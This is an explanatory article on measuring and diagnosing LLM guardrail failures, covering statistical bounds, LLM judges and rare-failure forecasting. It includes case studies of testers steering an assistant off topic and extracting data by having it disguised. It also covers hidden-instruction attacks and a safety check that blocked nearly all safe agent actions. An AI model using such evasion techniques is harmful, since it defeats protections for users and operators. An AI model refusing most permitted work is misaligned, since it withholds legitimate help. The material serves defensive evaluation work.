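IMDA refers readers to the pilot's main report for details, but the figure appears there without a derivation, in a guest article by Guardrails AI co-founder Safeer Mohiuddin. It may have come from dividing 1 by 0.0001, which gives the number of tests in which one failure occurs on average, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes for rare events in general. But there is still a 37% chance of seeing no failures in that many tests.

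The correct number strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that finding rare failures by brute force is impractical, since covering all five of IMDA's risks would take about 460,000 prompts. But the error matters if a team runs 10,000 prompts, finds no failures and reports 99.99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01%. The team could claim only that the rate is below about 0.09% with 99.99% confidence, or below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

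Mohiuddin recommends simulating thousands of varied users instead, and reporting results such as one critical failure per 5,000 runs. But one failure in 5,000 independent runs is weak evidence about the true failure rate, because it is compatible with anything from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 (a 95% interval).

### Passing by luck

A pass mark separates good applications from bad ones only imperfectly. For questions that a model should refuse, the Standardization Administration of China recommends a minimum refusal rate of 95%, which allows 15 failures in 300 questions.

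If the failures are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k failures in 300 is C(300, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions fail. The chance of passing is the sum of these probabilities from k = 0 to k = 15.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 92% | 3% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 94% | 28% |
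| 95% | 57% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 98% |

A service that refuses only 93% of such questions passes the test about one time in ten. If its provider runs the test three times with fresh questions and submits the best result, the chance of passing rises to more than one in four. An assessor should therefore ask how many times the provider ran the test.

To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the assessor would have to allow no more than eight failures in 300 questions. But then a service with a true rate of 97%, well above the threshold, would fail the test more than half the time. With 300 questions, the assessor can fail fewer good services only by passing more bad ones. Asking 3,000 questions would reduce both mistakes.

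### Why paraphrases add little

The formulas above assume that tests are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the retailer writes 100 fraud scenarios and has a language model write ten variants of each. That gives 1,000 prompts, but if the assistant fails on one version of "My neighbour said I could have her refund", it will probably fail on several of the others.

The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how closely results for variants of the same scenario agree. It is 0 if one variant's result says nothing about the others, and 1 if all ten always get the same result. With m variants per scenario, the number of independent tests that would estimate the failure rate equally precisely is

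n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

The divisor is called the design effect. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the retailer's 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, so the retailer's is about 2.3 times as wide as it would be if all 1,000 prompts were independent. Adding more variants hardly helps, because even 100 per scenario would give the retailer 10,000 prompts equivalent to only 198 independent ones, and no number of variants could raise that above 200. The retailer would learn more from writing another 100 scenarios.

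Correlation between answers to the same prompt can greatly reduce the amount of information a test provides. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name, collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

If no prompt fails, all the results are identical, and the retailer can't estimate the correlation from them. It could use the correlation from an earlier version that sometimes failed. With 182 as the number of tests, the rule of three gives a bound of 1.6%, but this is a rough substitute. Kaur recommends modelling the clustering directly with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each scenario has its own failure rate. With the same correlation of 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 1.0%. Counting only the 100 scenarios gives 3%, the cautious choice if the retailer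 knows nothing about the correlation. All three bounds are well above the 0.3% that the retailer would get by treating its 1,000 prompts as independent.

Paraphrases are still worth testing, because a test set with only one wording per scenario could miss the wording that fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

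Clustering is also less of a problem when the retailer compares two versions of its assistant on the same prompts. A hard scenario is hard for both versions, so much of the variation between scenarios cancels out.

### Repeated runs

Running the same prompt several times shows whether a failure is isolated or recurring. If a particular scam works on the assistant one time in twenty, ten runs have a 40% chance of revealing the failure, and 59 runs have a 95% chance.

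Angell and colleagues showed how much a single run can miss. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable reply to each. After 10,000 randomly drawn replies per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. These models had no guardrails, but an output filter that relies on a language model can vary in the same way.

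Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts, so the retailer has to treat them like paraphrases. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit, because counting each reply separately leaves the estimated rate unchanged but makes it look more certain than it is. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a researcher named Miller, whose statistical rule is to average the results for each question and then calculate the standard error from those averages.

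Suppose the retailer runs 200 unrelated prompts ten times each. The assistant never fails on 190 of them and fails half the time on the other ten, which makes 50 failures in 2,000 runs, or 2.5%. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 3.2%. Using each prompt's failure rate as one data point gives about 1.0% to 4.0%.

The retailer should report the number of prompts, the number of runs per prompt, the average failure rate, and the share of prompts that failed at least once. In this example, that share is 5%, twice the average failure rate. The share depends on the number of runs per prompt, so it means little without that number.

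Developers don't always report enough data to calculate both rates. According to Kaur, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can estimate what share of prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

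The report also needs to define what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, and repeats the calculation for three definitions: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus any failure to refuse, and both plus gibberish. A rate of 0.01% across the retailer's 100,000 daily messages would mean ten failures a day, and ten stolen refunds would be much worse than ten garbled sentences.

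### When a language model grades the answers

The retailer can't have people read 92,000 replies, so it will probably use an LLM judge. The judge will wrongly flag some replies as failures, and when real failures are rare, these errors can make up much of the measured failure rate.

Two numbers describe the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it marks as acceptable. Suppose the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 98%, and the judge marks 4% of replies as failures. The measured rate consists of the real failures that the judge caught plus its false alarms:

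measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.88, or about 2.3%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 227 are real failures, and the judge flags 205 of them. It also wrongly flags 195 other replies, so nearly half of the 400 it flags are not failures.

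#### How uncertain the correction is

The retailer has to estimate both numbers by having people grade some of the same replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the human grading and the test itself. Suppose the judge in the example graded 2,000 independent replies. If people had graded 100 real failures and 100 acceptable replies to measure its accuracy, the interval for the true failure rate would run from 0% to about 5%. With the same 100 failures but 1,000 acceptable replies, it would run from 0.9% to 3.7%.

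The acceptable replies matter more because the judge grades so many of them that a small error in its specificity has a large effect. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten human-graded examples of each kind and using the judge's early errors to decide which kind to collect more of.

This uncertainty can be large in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three false alarms in 94 are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 1% to 9%, a range wide enough to obscure a failure rate of 2%. To account for this uncertainty, the study repeated its correction for the judge's errors 10,000 times, randomly redrawing the papers and the judge's two accuracy figures each time, and reported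 the middle 95% of the results.

With very few human grades, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three examples for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the divisor gets close to zero. It also notes that reusing a judge's accuracy figures from one model on another assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both. After switching models, the retailer should have people grade a new sample without first seeing the judge's verdicts. The recommender study's grading form displayed the verdicts, which may have pulled people towards agreeing.

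Repeated ratings from the same LLM judge can't replace human grades. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to only one to two independent ratings.

#### When the judge finds nothing

A judge that reports no failures may have missed them all. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of multi-turn transaction assistants, concludes that without independent human grades, a judge's reported failure rate of 0% puts no upper bound on the true failure rate. If human grading shows that the judge catches 90% of failures, and it reports none in 300 independent replies, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3 ÷ (300 × 0.9), or 1.1%. If the judge catches only 20% of failures, the bound is 5%.

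Even rare false alarms can distort large tests for rare failures. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 10,000 replies to the same request. It would therefore report a harmful reply to 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. The 74% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B thus depends on a judge that almost never raises a false alarm. Their 18% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than one in 10,000, at least on that model's replies.

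### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate rare failures without running tens of thousands of tests per risk, by extrapolating from near misses. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs will usually look as safe in a single test as one that never fails, but its chance of failing is higher. The prompts with the highest chance of failing in a small test can indicate how likely the worst prompt in a larger set is to fail.

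The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each test prompt's failure probability, p, by running it many times or by reading the probability of a particular bad output directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, these points should often lie close to a straight line.
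4. Extend the line to the share of interest. For a deployment with 100,000 prompts, that is the score that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast misuse from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error over all sizes was about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence, and that probability could be tiny. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, 75% of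 the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that the highest scores keep following the line far beyond the tested range, and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in use. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same machine-generated requests, which made the second assumption easier to satisfy.

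Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts. They explain that a small test can miss rare, dangerous prompts. If one prompt in 300 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test with 44 prompts will probably contain none of them, and the line will describe only the milder ones. A retailer would have the same problem if its fraud filter didn't work in Welsh and its test set had no Welsh messages.

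They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In an artificial password-guarding task, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer. A retailer that rents its model from a supplier usually couldn't do this training.

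Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare failure on a given request by making such failures more common. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often, collect replies from the altered version, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered version. A harmful reply that the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure.

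These experiments measured language models on their own, and the methods are harder to use on an application with guardrails. The retailer can usually see only the final reply, so it would have to run each prompt many times instead of reading probabilities from the model. Fixed rules add another difficulty because they give the same result for a message every time and don't show how close it came to getting through. The retailer could perhaps estimate this from its fraud classifier's scores, but it would have to check forecasts based on those scores against a larger test before relying on them.

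### People who search for failures

All of these bounds assume that the messages people send after launch resemble the test messages. Scammers can break this assumption because they choose the messages that work.

Suppose the retailer runs 30,000 independent attack messages without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate. Then somebody discovers that the assistant pays out whenever a message is written as a poem about a kettle, and posts the trick online. If half of the next day's 100 attacks use it, that day's failure rate is at least 50%. The earlier bound was correct for messages like those in the test, which included hardly any poems. Kaur shows mathematically that a kind of input can be arbitrarily rare in a test and still make up nearly all of the input in use. A test without failures therefore limits failures in use only if something else links the test inputs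 to the inputs in use.

By the formula at the start of this section, even a scammer with no special skill has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts, if each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time. A scammer who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts. The forecasts don't account for this learning either, because Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies.

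Red teaming addresses this more directly, but its results need different arithmetic. When a tester sends 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial rather than 100. If the campaign finds no failures, the rule of three would treat it as a single clean test, which is almost worthless as evidence. The strength of the evidence depends instead on how often the same campaign would have succeeded against an unsafe application.

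In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe applications and 10% of acceptable ones, so a clean result is nine times as likely from an acceptable application as from an unsafe one. The retailer would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe applications and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable application.

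The retailer can estimate the first of these percentages by giving its red team a version of the assistant with a known weakness, such as a disabled fraud filter, without telling the team about it. If several separate teams fail to get a refund out of that version, their failure to get one out of the real assistant is very little evidence that it is safe.

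## Finding out why a guardrail failed

Suppose a red-team tester tells the real assistant that she is collecting a refund for her neighbour, and the application pays £35 to the wrong card. The cause could be a typing error in a configuration file, or a weakness that no filter can remove. These need different fixes, so the retailer should find the cause before it changes anything.

### Four possible causes

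The easiest cause to fix is a wrong configuration, where the software correctly follows the wrong settings. When NeMo Guardrails uses a second language model to check messages, the answer "yes" means "block", as NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* explains. A developer at the retailer might write the prompt "Is this refund request legitimate?" The model would then answer "yes" for honest customers, and the filter would block them and let fraudsters through. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, a reference page for the code that interprets these answers, tells developers who write their own prompts to adapt that code to match.

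A setting that suits one product can also be wrong for another. NVIDIA's longer sample prompt includes a rule to block any message that contains code. That rule would rarely affect a kettle shop, but it would block ordinary requests to a coding assistant. NVIDIA describes its sample prompts as only a starting point.

A second possible cause is a defect in the framework that makes it mishandle correct settings. NVIDIA says that before version 0.24.0, the library's server could report that a message had passed a check when the requested filters could not run on it. It also says that an earlier release, 0.8.3, fixed the setting that reduces randomness in two kinds of language-model check. The retailer would have needed an upgrade or a workaround for either problem, since rewriting the fraud policy would not have helped.

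The filter may also lack coverage, so that it runs correctly but doesn't recognise this kind of content. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a test by the company Mozilla.ai, found that one detector was effective at spotting instructions planted in emails and tables, but that the adjustable language-model judges struggled to spot faulty function calls. A retailer that used only the detector would have little protection against a refund call with the wrong amount.

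*Quantifying the Safety Tax* (Liu, March 2026) gives a clearer example. Liu sent 250 emails and documents with hidden instructions to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With written instructions as the only defence, 28.9% of the attacks succeeded. With Guardrails AI, 31.0% succeeded, because Liu had the model itself state whether a request was safe, and the framework checked only the format of that statement. If a hidden instruction misled the model, the model would state that the request was safe and the check would pass. NeMo Guardrails, which he had set up to check the content, cut the figure to 10.5%.

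Finally, the task may be impossible for any text filter to do reliably. A customer who writes that her kettle arrived cracked uses the same words whether or not it did, so a better classifier can't tell which customers are lying. In other cases the information is in the text, but an attacker can disguise it in more ways than anyone can list.

### The 2023 tests of NeMo Guardrails

A 2023 dispute shows how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. NVIDIA released the first version of NeMo Guardrails, 0.1.0, in April of that year and labelled it an alpha. On 31 May, the AI security company Robust Intelligence published the first half of a two-part test, *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023).

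#### The jobs-report assistant

The testers started with one of NVIDIA's own examples, an assistant meant to answer questions about the US government's April 2023 jobs report and politely decline all others. It ran on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. The restriction generally worked on simple off-topic questions, but the testers found it fairly easy to get around by mixing relevant and irrelevant material. Questions about health care worked well as a first step, presumably because the jobs report mentions that sector several times. The testers then moved gradually further off topic, until the assistant was answering questions about the *Back to the Future* films, the Franco-Prussian War, and a former US president. It still answered only factual questions.

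The assistant also behaved erratically and could act very differently after a restart. In one conversation it kept following an instruction from two messages earlier, and in another it asked itself a question and answered it. Near the end of one chat, it refused a relevant question about the jobs report with a stock "I don't know".

A chat model receives the conversation so far with every new message, so an old instruction can easily affect a later reply. The refusal of a relevant question is more worrying because it suggests that the conversation had changed how the guardrail treated new messages.

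#### The phone-plan assistant

For the second experiment, Robust Intelligence invented a phone company with 50 plans and adapted NVIDIA's examples to recommend them. When the testers supplied the plans as a formatted table, the assistant made up all the details. They then rewrote the table as sentences, and in a third version they added NVIDIA's fact check.

This version answered the first three questions almost perfectly, except that it promised 30 GB of data a month and then offered a plan that contradicted this. On the fourth, it recommended a nonexistent "plan 55" with 30 GB a month for 69.99. None of the real plans had that much data or cost that much, but the answer still passed the fact check.

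*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the fact check as a single question to a language model. The library gave the model some evidence and the assistant's reply, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether the evidence supported the reply. NVIDIA told the testers that the model had trouble verifying many facts in one query.

NVIDIA's own measurements from November 2023 are consistent with that explanation. When each answer came with just one passage of evidence, text-davinci-003 correctly rejected 93 of 100 false answers. It also rejected 30 of 100 true ones, so using it would have blocked many good replies. The failure on the phone plans therefore looks like a lack of coverage. Ordinary code that looked up the plan number in the company's list would have caught plan 55 every time.

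#### Three attempts to stop leaks

In the third experiment, the testers gave an assistant access to a table of invented employees, each with a fake nine-digit social security number. Version 0.1.0 had no filter for personal data, so the testers wrote one and improved it twice.

| Filter | What it looked for in a reply | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Word rule | the name of the column with the numbers | a reply with altered characters |
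| Pattern rule | nine digits in the usual format | a number in another form, with several digits wrong |
| Language-model check | any information about the numbers | the correct last four digits of one employee's number |

The second leak was of little use because the number was wrong, though the testers thought further questions might have corrected it. The third leak was accurate. The testers concluded that improving the filters had become a "futile cat-and-mouse game", since a user can always ask the assistant to disguise the data differently or give it out in smaller pieces. They expected better models to make the problem worse, because a better model would more accurately follow instructions for disguising the data. They advised removing the personal data from the assistant's reach.

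#### How much the tests prove

These tests were informal, and Robust Intelligence describes only a handful of conversations. It doesn't report how many attempts it made, how often they succeeded, or how the same assistant behaved without guardrails. The testers admitted that they were new to the library, that their personal-data filters might not be the best the library offered, and that their prompt for the language-model check might have been poor. Their company also sold a competing product, AI Firewall, and ended both articles by inviting readers to ask for a demonstration.

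A single invented plan shows that the fact check could miss one. But a few conversations are not enough to estimate how often such failures happened, and they are weak evidence about why.

### What the two sides disagreed about

NVIDIA had warned that it provided its examples to show how to build rules, "not as out-of-the-box safety features", and strongly recommended strengthening them before production use. The testers quoted this warning but still thought that some of the behaviour, including the differences between sessions, seemed "more fundamental" than immature rules could explain. They couldn't tell whether the variation came from the guardrails, the model or both.

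Robust Intelligence wrote that the library's rules could "undoubtedly" be refined and that the project was moving in the right direction. But it treated the personal-data case as a design error that refinement would not fix.

NVIDIA seems to have largely agreed about that case. According to Robust Intelligence, the library's developers discouraged using guardrails to protect private data in this way. Later in 2023, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA called their approach "not a perfect solution" and advised against relying on it alone, especially for safety. The remaining dispute was whether better rules would have fixed the erratic jobs-report assistant.

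NVIDIA's measurements suggest that better rules would have helped. In June 2023, NVIDIA tested how well text-davinci-003 could identify a customer's intent, which the dialogue rules depend on, using 231 banking messages that covered 77 intents. The model was right 50% of the time with one example sentence per intent, 65% with three, and 77% with all available examples. A more compact prompt raised that to 86%.

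An assistant with only a few examples would therefore often apply the wrong rule, and a developer could fix much of that by adding more examples. But the best of these set-ups still mislabelled about one message in seven, even though nobody in that test was trying to confuse it. Both sides were partly right, but we can't tell from the 2023 conversations how much of the trouble came from each source, because the testers never changed one part of the system while keeping the conversation the same.

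### What later versions changed

By the time the second article appeared, NVIDIA had fixed one of the problems and said it planned to address the others. Version 0.2.0, released on 31 May 2023, the same day as the first article, set the randomness to zero for several internal steps, including naming the user's intent, choosing the next step and checking facts. It also fixed a bug in multi-turn conversations. Some of the erratic behaviour in 0.1.0 may therefore have come from the framework's own defaults rather than from a fault in the example rules or a limit of filtering, though no published test confirms this.

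Version 0.6.0, the first beta, followed in December 2023. According to NVIDIA, it added a sensitive-data filter based on Presidio, an open-source tool that detects items such as names and phone numbers. It also merged the original example assistants into one and removed the originals.

The same version added a second way to check facts, a small trained model called AlignScore. In NVIDIA's tests, the larger AlignScore model withheld far fewer good answers than the older check, which used text-davinci-003. It accepted 87 of 100 true answers, compared with 70, and was about six times as fast. It rejected 90 of 100 false answers, slightly fewer than the older check. It isn't clear that AlignScore would have caught plan 55, because this test also used one short passage per answer.

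Presidio could also have replaced the testers' home-made pattern rule. It would probably have helped less with the last leak, since four digits on their own look like part of an order number or a year.

The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to recent versions of the library. Nobody can repeat the tests exactly, because OpenAI has retired text-davinci-003. A company that wants to know whether these failures persist has to run similar tests on its own application.

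### A procedure for finding the cause

The retailer can find the cause of a failure more easily than the 2023 testers could, because it controls every part of its application and can change one part at a time. Before changing anything, the team should save the conversation that led to the wrong refund, the software and model versions, the verdicts and scores, and the exact text that each filter received, which may differ from what the tester typed.

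#### Repeat the input

The team replays the whole conversation 20 times, each time in a new session with the same starting records. If the refund goes out every time, the cause is stable and the remaining steps should be quick. If it goes out only three times, some part of the system varies at random, perhaps the main model, the intent label or a language-model check, and the team has to repeat every later test as well.

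Testers should also send the last message alone in a new session. If the guardrail fails only when the message follows the original conversation, the earlier messages are part of the cause, and a filter that checks one message at a time may never detect the problem.

#### Send it to the filter directly

The team sends the saved text to the library's function that runs only the filters. This function, available since version 0.21.0, returns a result of passed, modified or blocked, according to NVIDIA.

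If the filter blocks the text here but the application still paid the refund, the filter can recognise the fraud and the fault is in how the application uses it. The message may have taken a route that skipped the filter, or a misspelt name may have switched the filter off. To tell a wrong configuration from a framework defect, the team can reduce the configuration to this one filter and connect the fake model from NVIDIA's test tools, set to answer "yes". If the message still gets through, the framework is mishandling a clear verdict, and the team should report a defect or upgrade. If the framework blocks the message, the team can restore its own settings one at a time until the failure returns.

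If the filter passes the text when tested directly, the problem is probably in the filter itself. The team should first confirm that the filter ran by sending a message it should clearly block. This matters most when testing through the server on an older version such as 0.23.0, which could report a pass for a filter that had not run.

#### Compare the score with the cut-off

A classifier's score shows how close it came to the right decision. Suppose the retailer's fraud classifier blocks messages that score above 0.91.

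- A score of 0.88 means that the classifier found the message suspicious but the cut-off was slightly too high to block it. A lower cut-off would catch it, and the team can work out how many more honest customers that would block.
- A score of 0.03 means that the classifier saw nothing wrong. Any cut-off low enough to catch this message would block nearly everyone, so the filter lacks coverage or the message contains no sign of fraud.
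- A score of 0.97 should have led to a block. The team should look for a reversed comparison, a different cut-off in the live settings, or a defect.

A language-model check usually gives no score, so the team reads the model's raw output instead. If the output was "yes, block this" and the message still passed, the code that interprets the output is at fault. If the output was "no", the team should look at the prompt and the model.

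#### Change the detector but keep the framework

Next, the team replaces only the filter's classifier or checking model. In January 2024, NVIDIA compared two input filters this way on ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 user messages, 730 of them harmful. The rates below are calculated from NVIDIA's published figures.

| Input filter in NeMo Guardrails | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model check with the longer sample prompt | 15% | about 35% |
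| Llama Guard | 56% | about 2% |

The framework was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the detector and its prompt. A user who tried only the language-model check might have concluded that NeMo Guardrails blocks a third of harmless messages. NVIDIA called this check "overly defensive" and planned to try other prompts. In an earlier test with the shorter sample prompt, the same model allowed 97 of 100 helpful requests, though those requests may have been easier to judge.

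If another detector catches the message about the neighbour's refund, the original one lacked coverage, and the retailer can train it on similar messages or replace it. If several different detectors all miss the message, the team should show the same text to a few experienced staff, with no other information. If they spot the fraud easily, training may still help. If they can't, perhaps because neighbours often do collect refunds for each other, the text doesn't contain enough information for a filter to detect the fraud. The retailer should then use a trust boundary, such as a rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.

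#### Test the fix on new wordings

A fix that blocks the original message may not block others like it. To test this, someone who hasn't seen the fix should write perhaps 50 new messages with the same dishonest aim, along with 50 honest ones that resemble them, such as a message from a man asking where his mother's refund has gone. If the filter catches the original but only ten of the new dishonest messages, the team has fixed little more than the original wording. If it catches 48 of them but also blocks 30 of the honest ones, the team has mostly made the filter stricter.

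If each fix fails on the next batch, the retailer should suspect that no text filter can do the task. Robust Intelligence reached that view after three rounds. But repeated failure can also mean that the people writing the filters lack skill. For some tasks, mathematical proofs give a firmer answer about whether a filter can work.

### The AgentTrust comparison

*AgentTrust* (2026) presents a system that checks an AI agent's actions, such as shell commands and file operations, before the agent carries them out. It compares the system with several alternatives, two of which use DeepSeek-V3, an open language model. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 3.2% of safe actions when it judged them on its own, but 98.4% when it worked inside NeMo Guardrails.

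This appears to be strong evidence that the framework makes a good model perform badly. The comparison used 630 actions, 188 of them safe, so the percentages correspond to six wrong verdicts on safe actions for the model alone and 185 inside NeMo Guardrails. Warnings on safe actions also counted as errors, so some of the six may not have been blocks. On a separate set of 300 actions, the rates were 7.5% for the model alone and 96.2% inside NeMo Guardrails. The difference is too large and consistent to be chance.

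*AgentTrust* attributes the result to the framework's purpose, arguing that NVIDIA designed the input filters to moderate chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. It says the result is "not a tuning artifact". But the experiment changed both the framework and the prompt. When the model ran alone, it used a judge prompt, and the version printed in the paper tells it to flag only genuinely risky actions and to treat standard development tasks as safe. Inside NeMo Guardrails, it used a different custom prompt, which the paper doesn't print. Separating the two explanations would require testing each prompt with and without the framework, but the paper reports only two of those four combinations.

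| | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepSeek-V3 inside NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt | 3.2% | not tested |
| Custom prompt for NeMo Guardrails | not tested | 98.4% |

#### What the published figures can rule out

A simple reversal of the model's answers can't explain why the NeMo Guardrails set-up failed, because it stopped all 344 actions that it should have blocked. If the custom prompt had asked whether an action was safe, the model would have answered "yes" for safe actions, and the framework would have blocked them. But the model would also have answered "no" for dangerous actions, and the framework would have let them through.

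The set-up barely distinguished safe actions from dangerous ones. A filter that blocked everything would have given the right verdict on 344 of the 630 actions, or 54.6%. This one was right on 347, or 55.1%, because it allowed three of the safe actions.

An overly strict prompt would produce this pattern. For instance, NVIDIA's longer sample prompt includes a line instructing the checker to block anything that contains code or asks it to execute code, which covers a large share of the actions in the test. If the custom prompt kept that line, deleting it might remove most of the false blocks.

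The median check took 4.3 seconds inside NeMo Guardrails and 1.3 seconds with the model alone. A blocked message never reaches the main model, so a single yes-or-no check should not have taken three times as long. Perhaps the filter allowed many of the commands, the main model then replied that it couldn't run them, and the test program counted that reply as a block. Slow retries could also explain the extra time. The logs would show which happened.

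Two other results make it unlikely that the framework inevitably blocks everything. Liu gave NeMo Guardrails a prompt that explicitly permitted educational questions and innocent uses of alarming words. With that prompt, it blocked none of 241 harmless requests, some of them about deleting databases or killing computer processes. The 95% upper bound on its false-block rate is therefore about 1.2% for requests like these. However, the result comes from a personal blog post about one model, and Liu tested questions to a chatbot, which are easier to recognise as harmless than bare commands.

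The other result comes from *AgentTrust*'s own system, which used DeepSeek-V3 to recheck every action that its rules had not already blocked. The system wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe actions, so DeepSeek-V3 can evidently work inside a larger checking system without flagging nearly everything.

#### Who ran the test

The comparison also comes from the developers of one of the competing systems. Their own rules wrongly flagged 2.1% of the safe actions and missed 6.4% of those they should have blocked. But when an action in the test set exposed a missing rule, the developers added the rule and kept the action in the test. They acknowledge that the result is therefore not a test on unseen cases. The paper describes no similar effort to improve the prompt for NeMo Guardrails after it blocked 98.4% of the safe actions, though anyone who saw that rate in their own product would surely have looked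 for a mistake before launch.

#### How to settle the question

A team that wanted to use NeMo Guardrails for this job could fill in the missing half of the table in an afternoon with two more tests. The first would send the custom prompt to DeepSeek-V3 without the framework. The second would reword the judge prompt to ask for a yes or no, so that the library can interpret the answer, and run it inside the framework.

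If the custom judge prompt flags nearly every safe action even when run alone, the prompt is the problem, which is a configuration error. If the prompt works well alone but blocks nearly everything inside the framework, the team should call the filter directly and read the model's raw answers. If those answers are correct but the verdicts are wrong, the fault is probably in the code that interprets the answers, in either the framework or the test program. If the filter returns "passed" for the safe actions, the test program is probably miscounting the main model's replies.

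The team might also find that DeepSeek-V3 gives sensible answers to most commands and errs only when the right answer depends on information it can't see. *AgentTrust* describes one such case, a command that uploads data to a website. The upload is harmless or catastrophic depending on the data, which the command's text doesn't show.

After making any changes, the team should test the guardrail on new commands, both safe and dangerous. The current setup caught every dangerous action by blocking almost everything, and a careless fix could block so little that dangerous actions get through along with the safe ones.

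## What text filters cannot guarantee

A company that promises "rule-based safety" could mean rules that judge what a text means, such as "block anyone who asks for a refund on somebody else's order", or rules that limit the data and actions the model can reach, such as "pay refunds only to the card that paid for the order". A retailer can enforce the card rule from its own records without interpreting the customer's message. The rule about somebody else's order always involves interpretation, even if a developer writes it as a fixed pattern, because the developer has to guess which words a fraudster will use.

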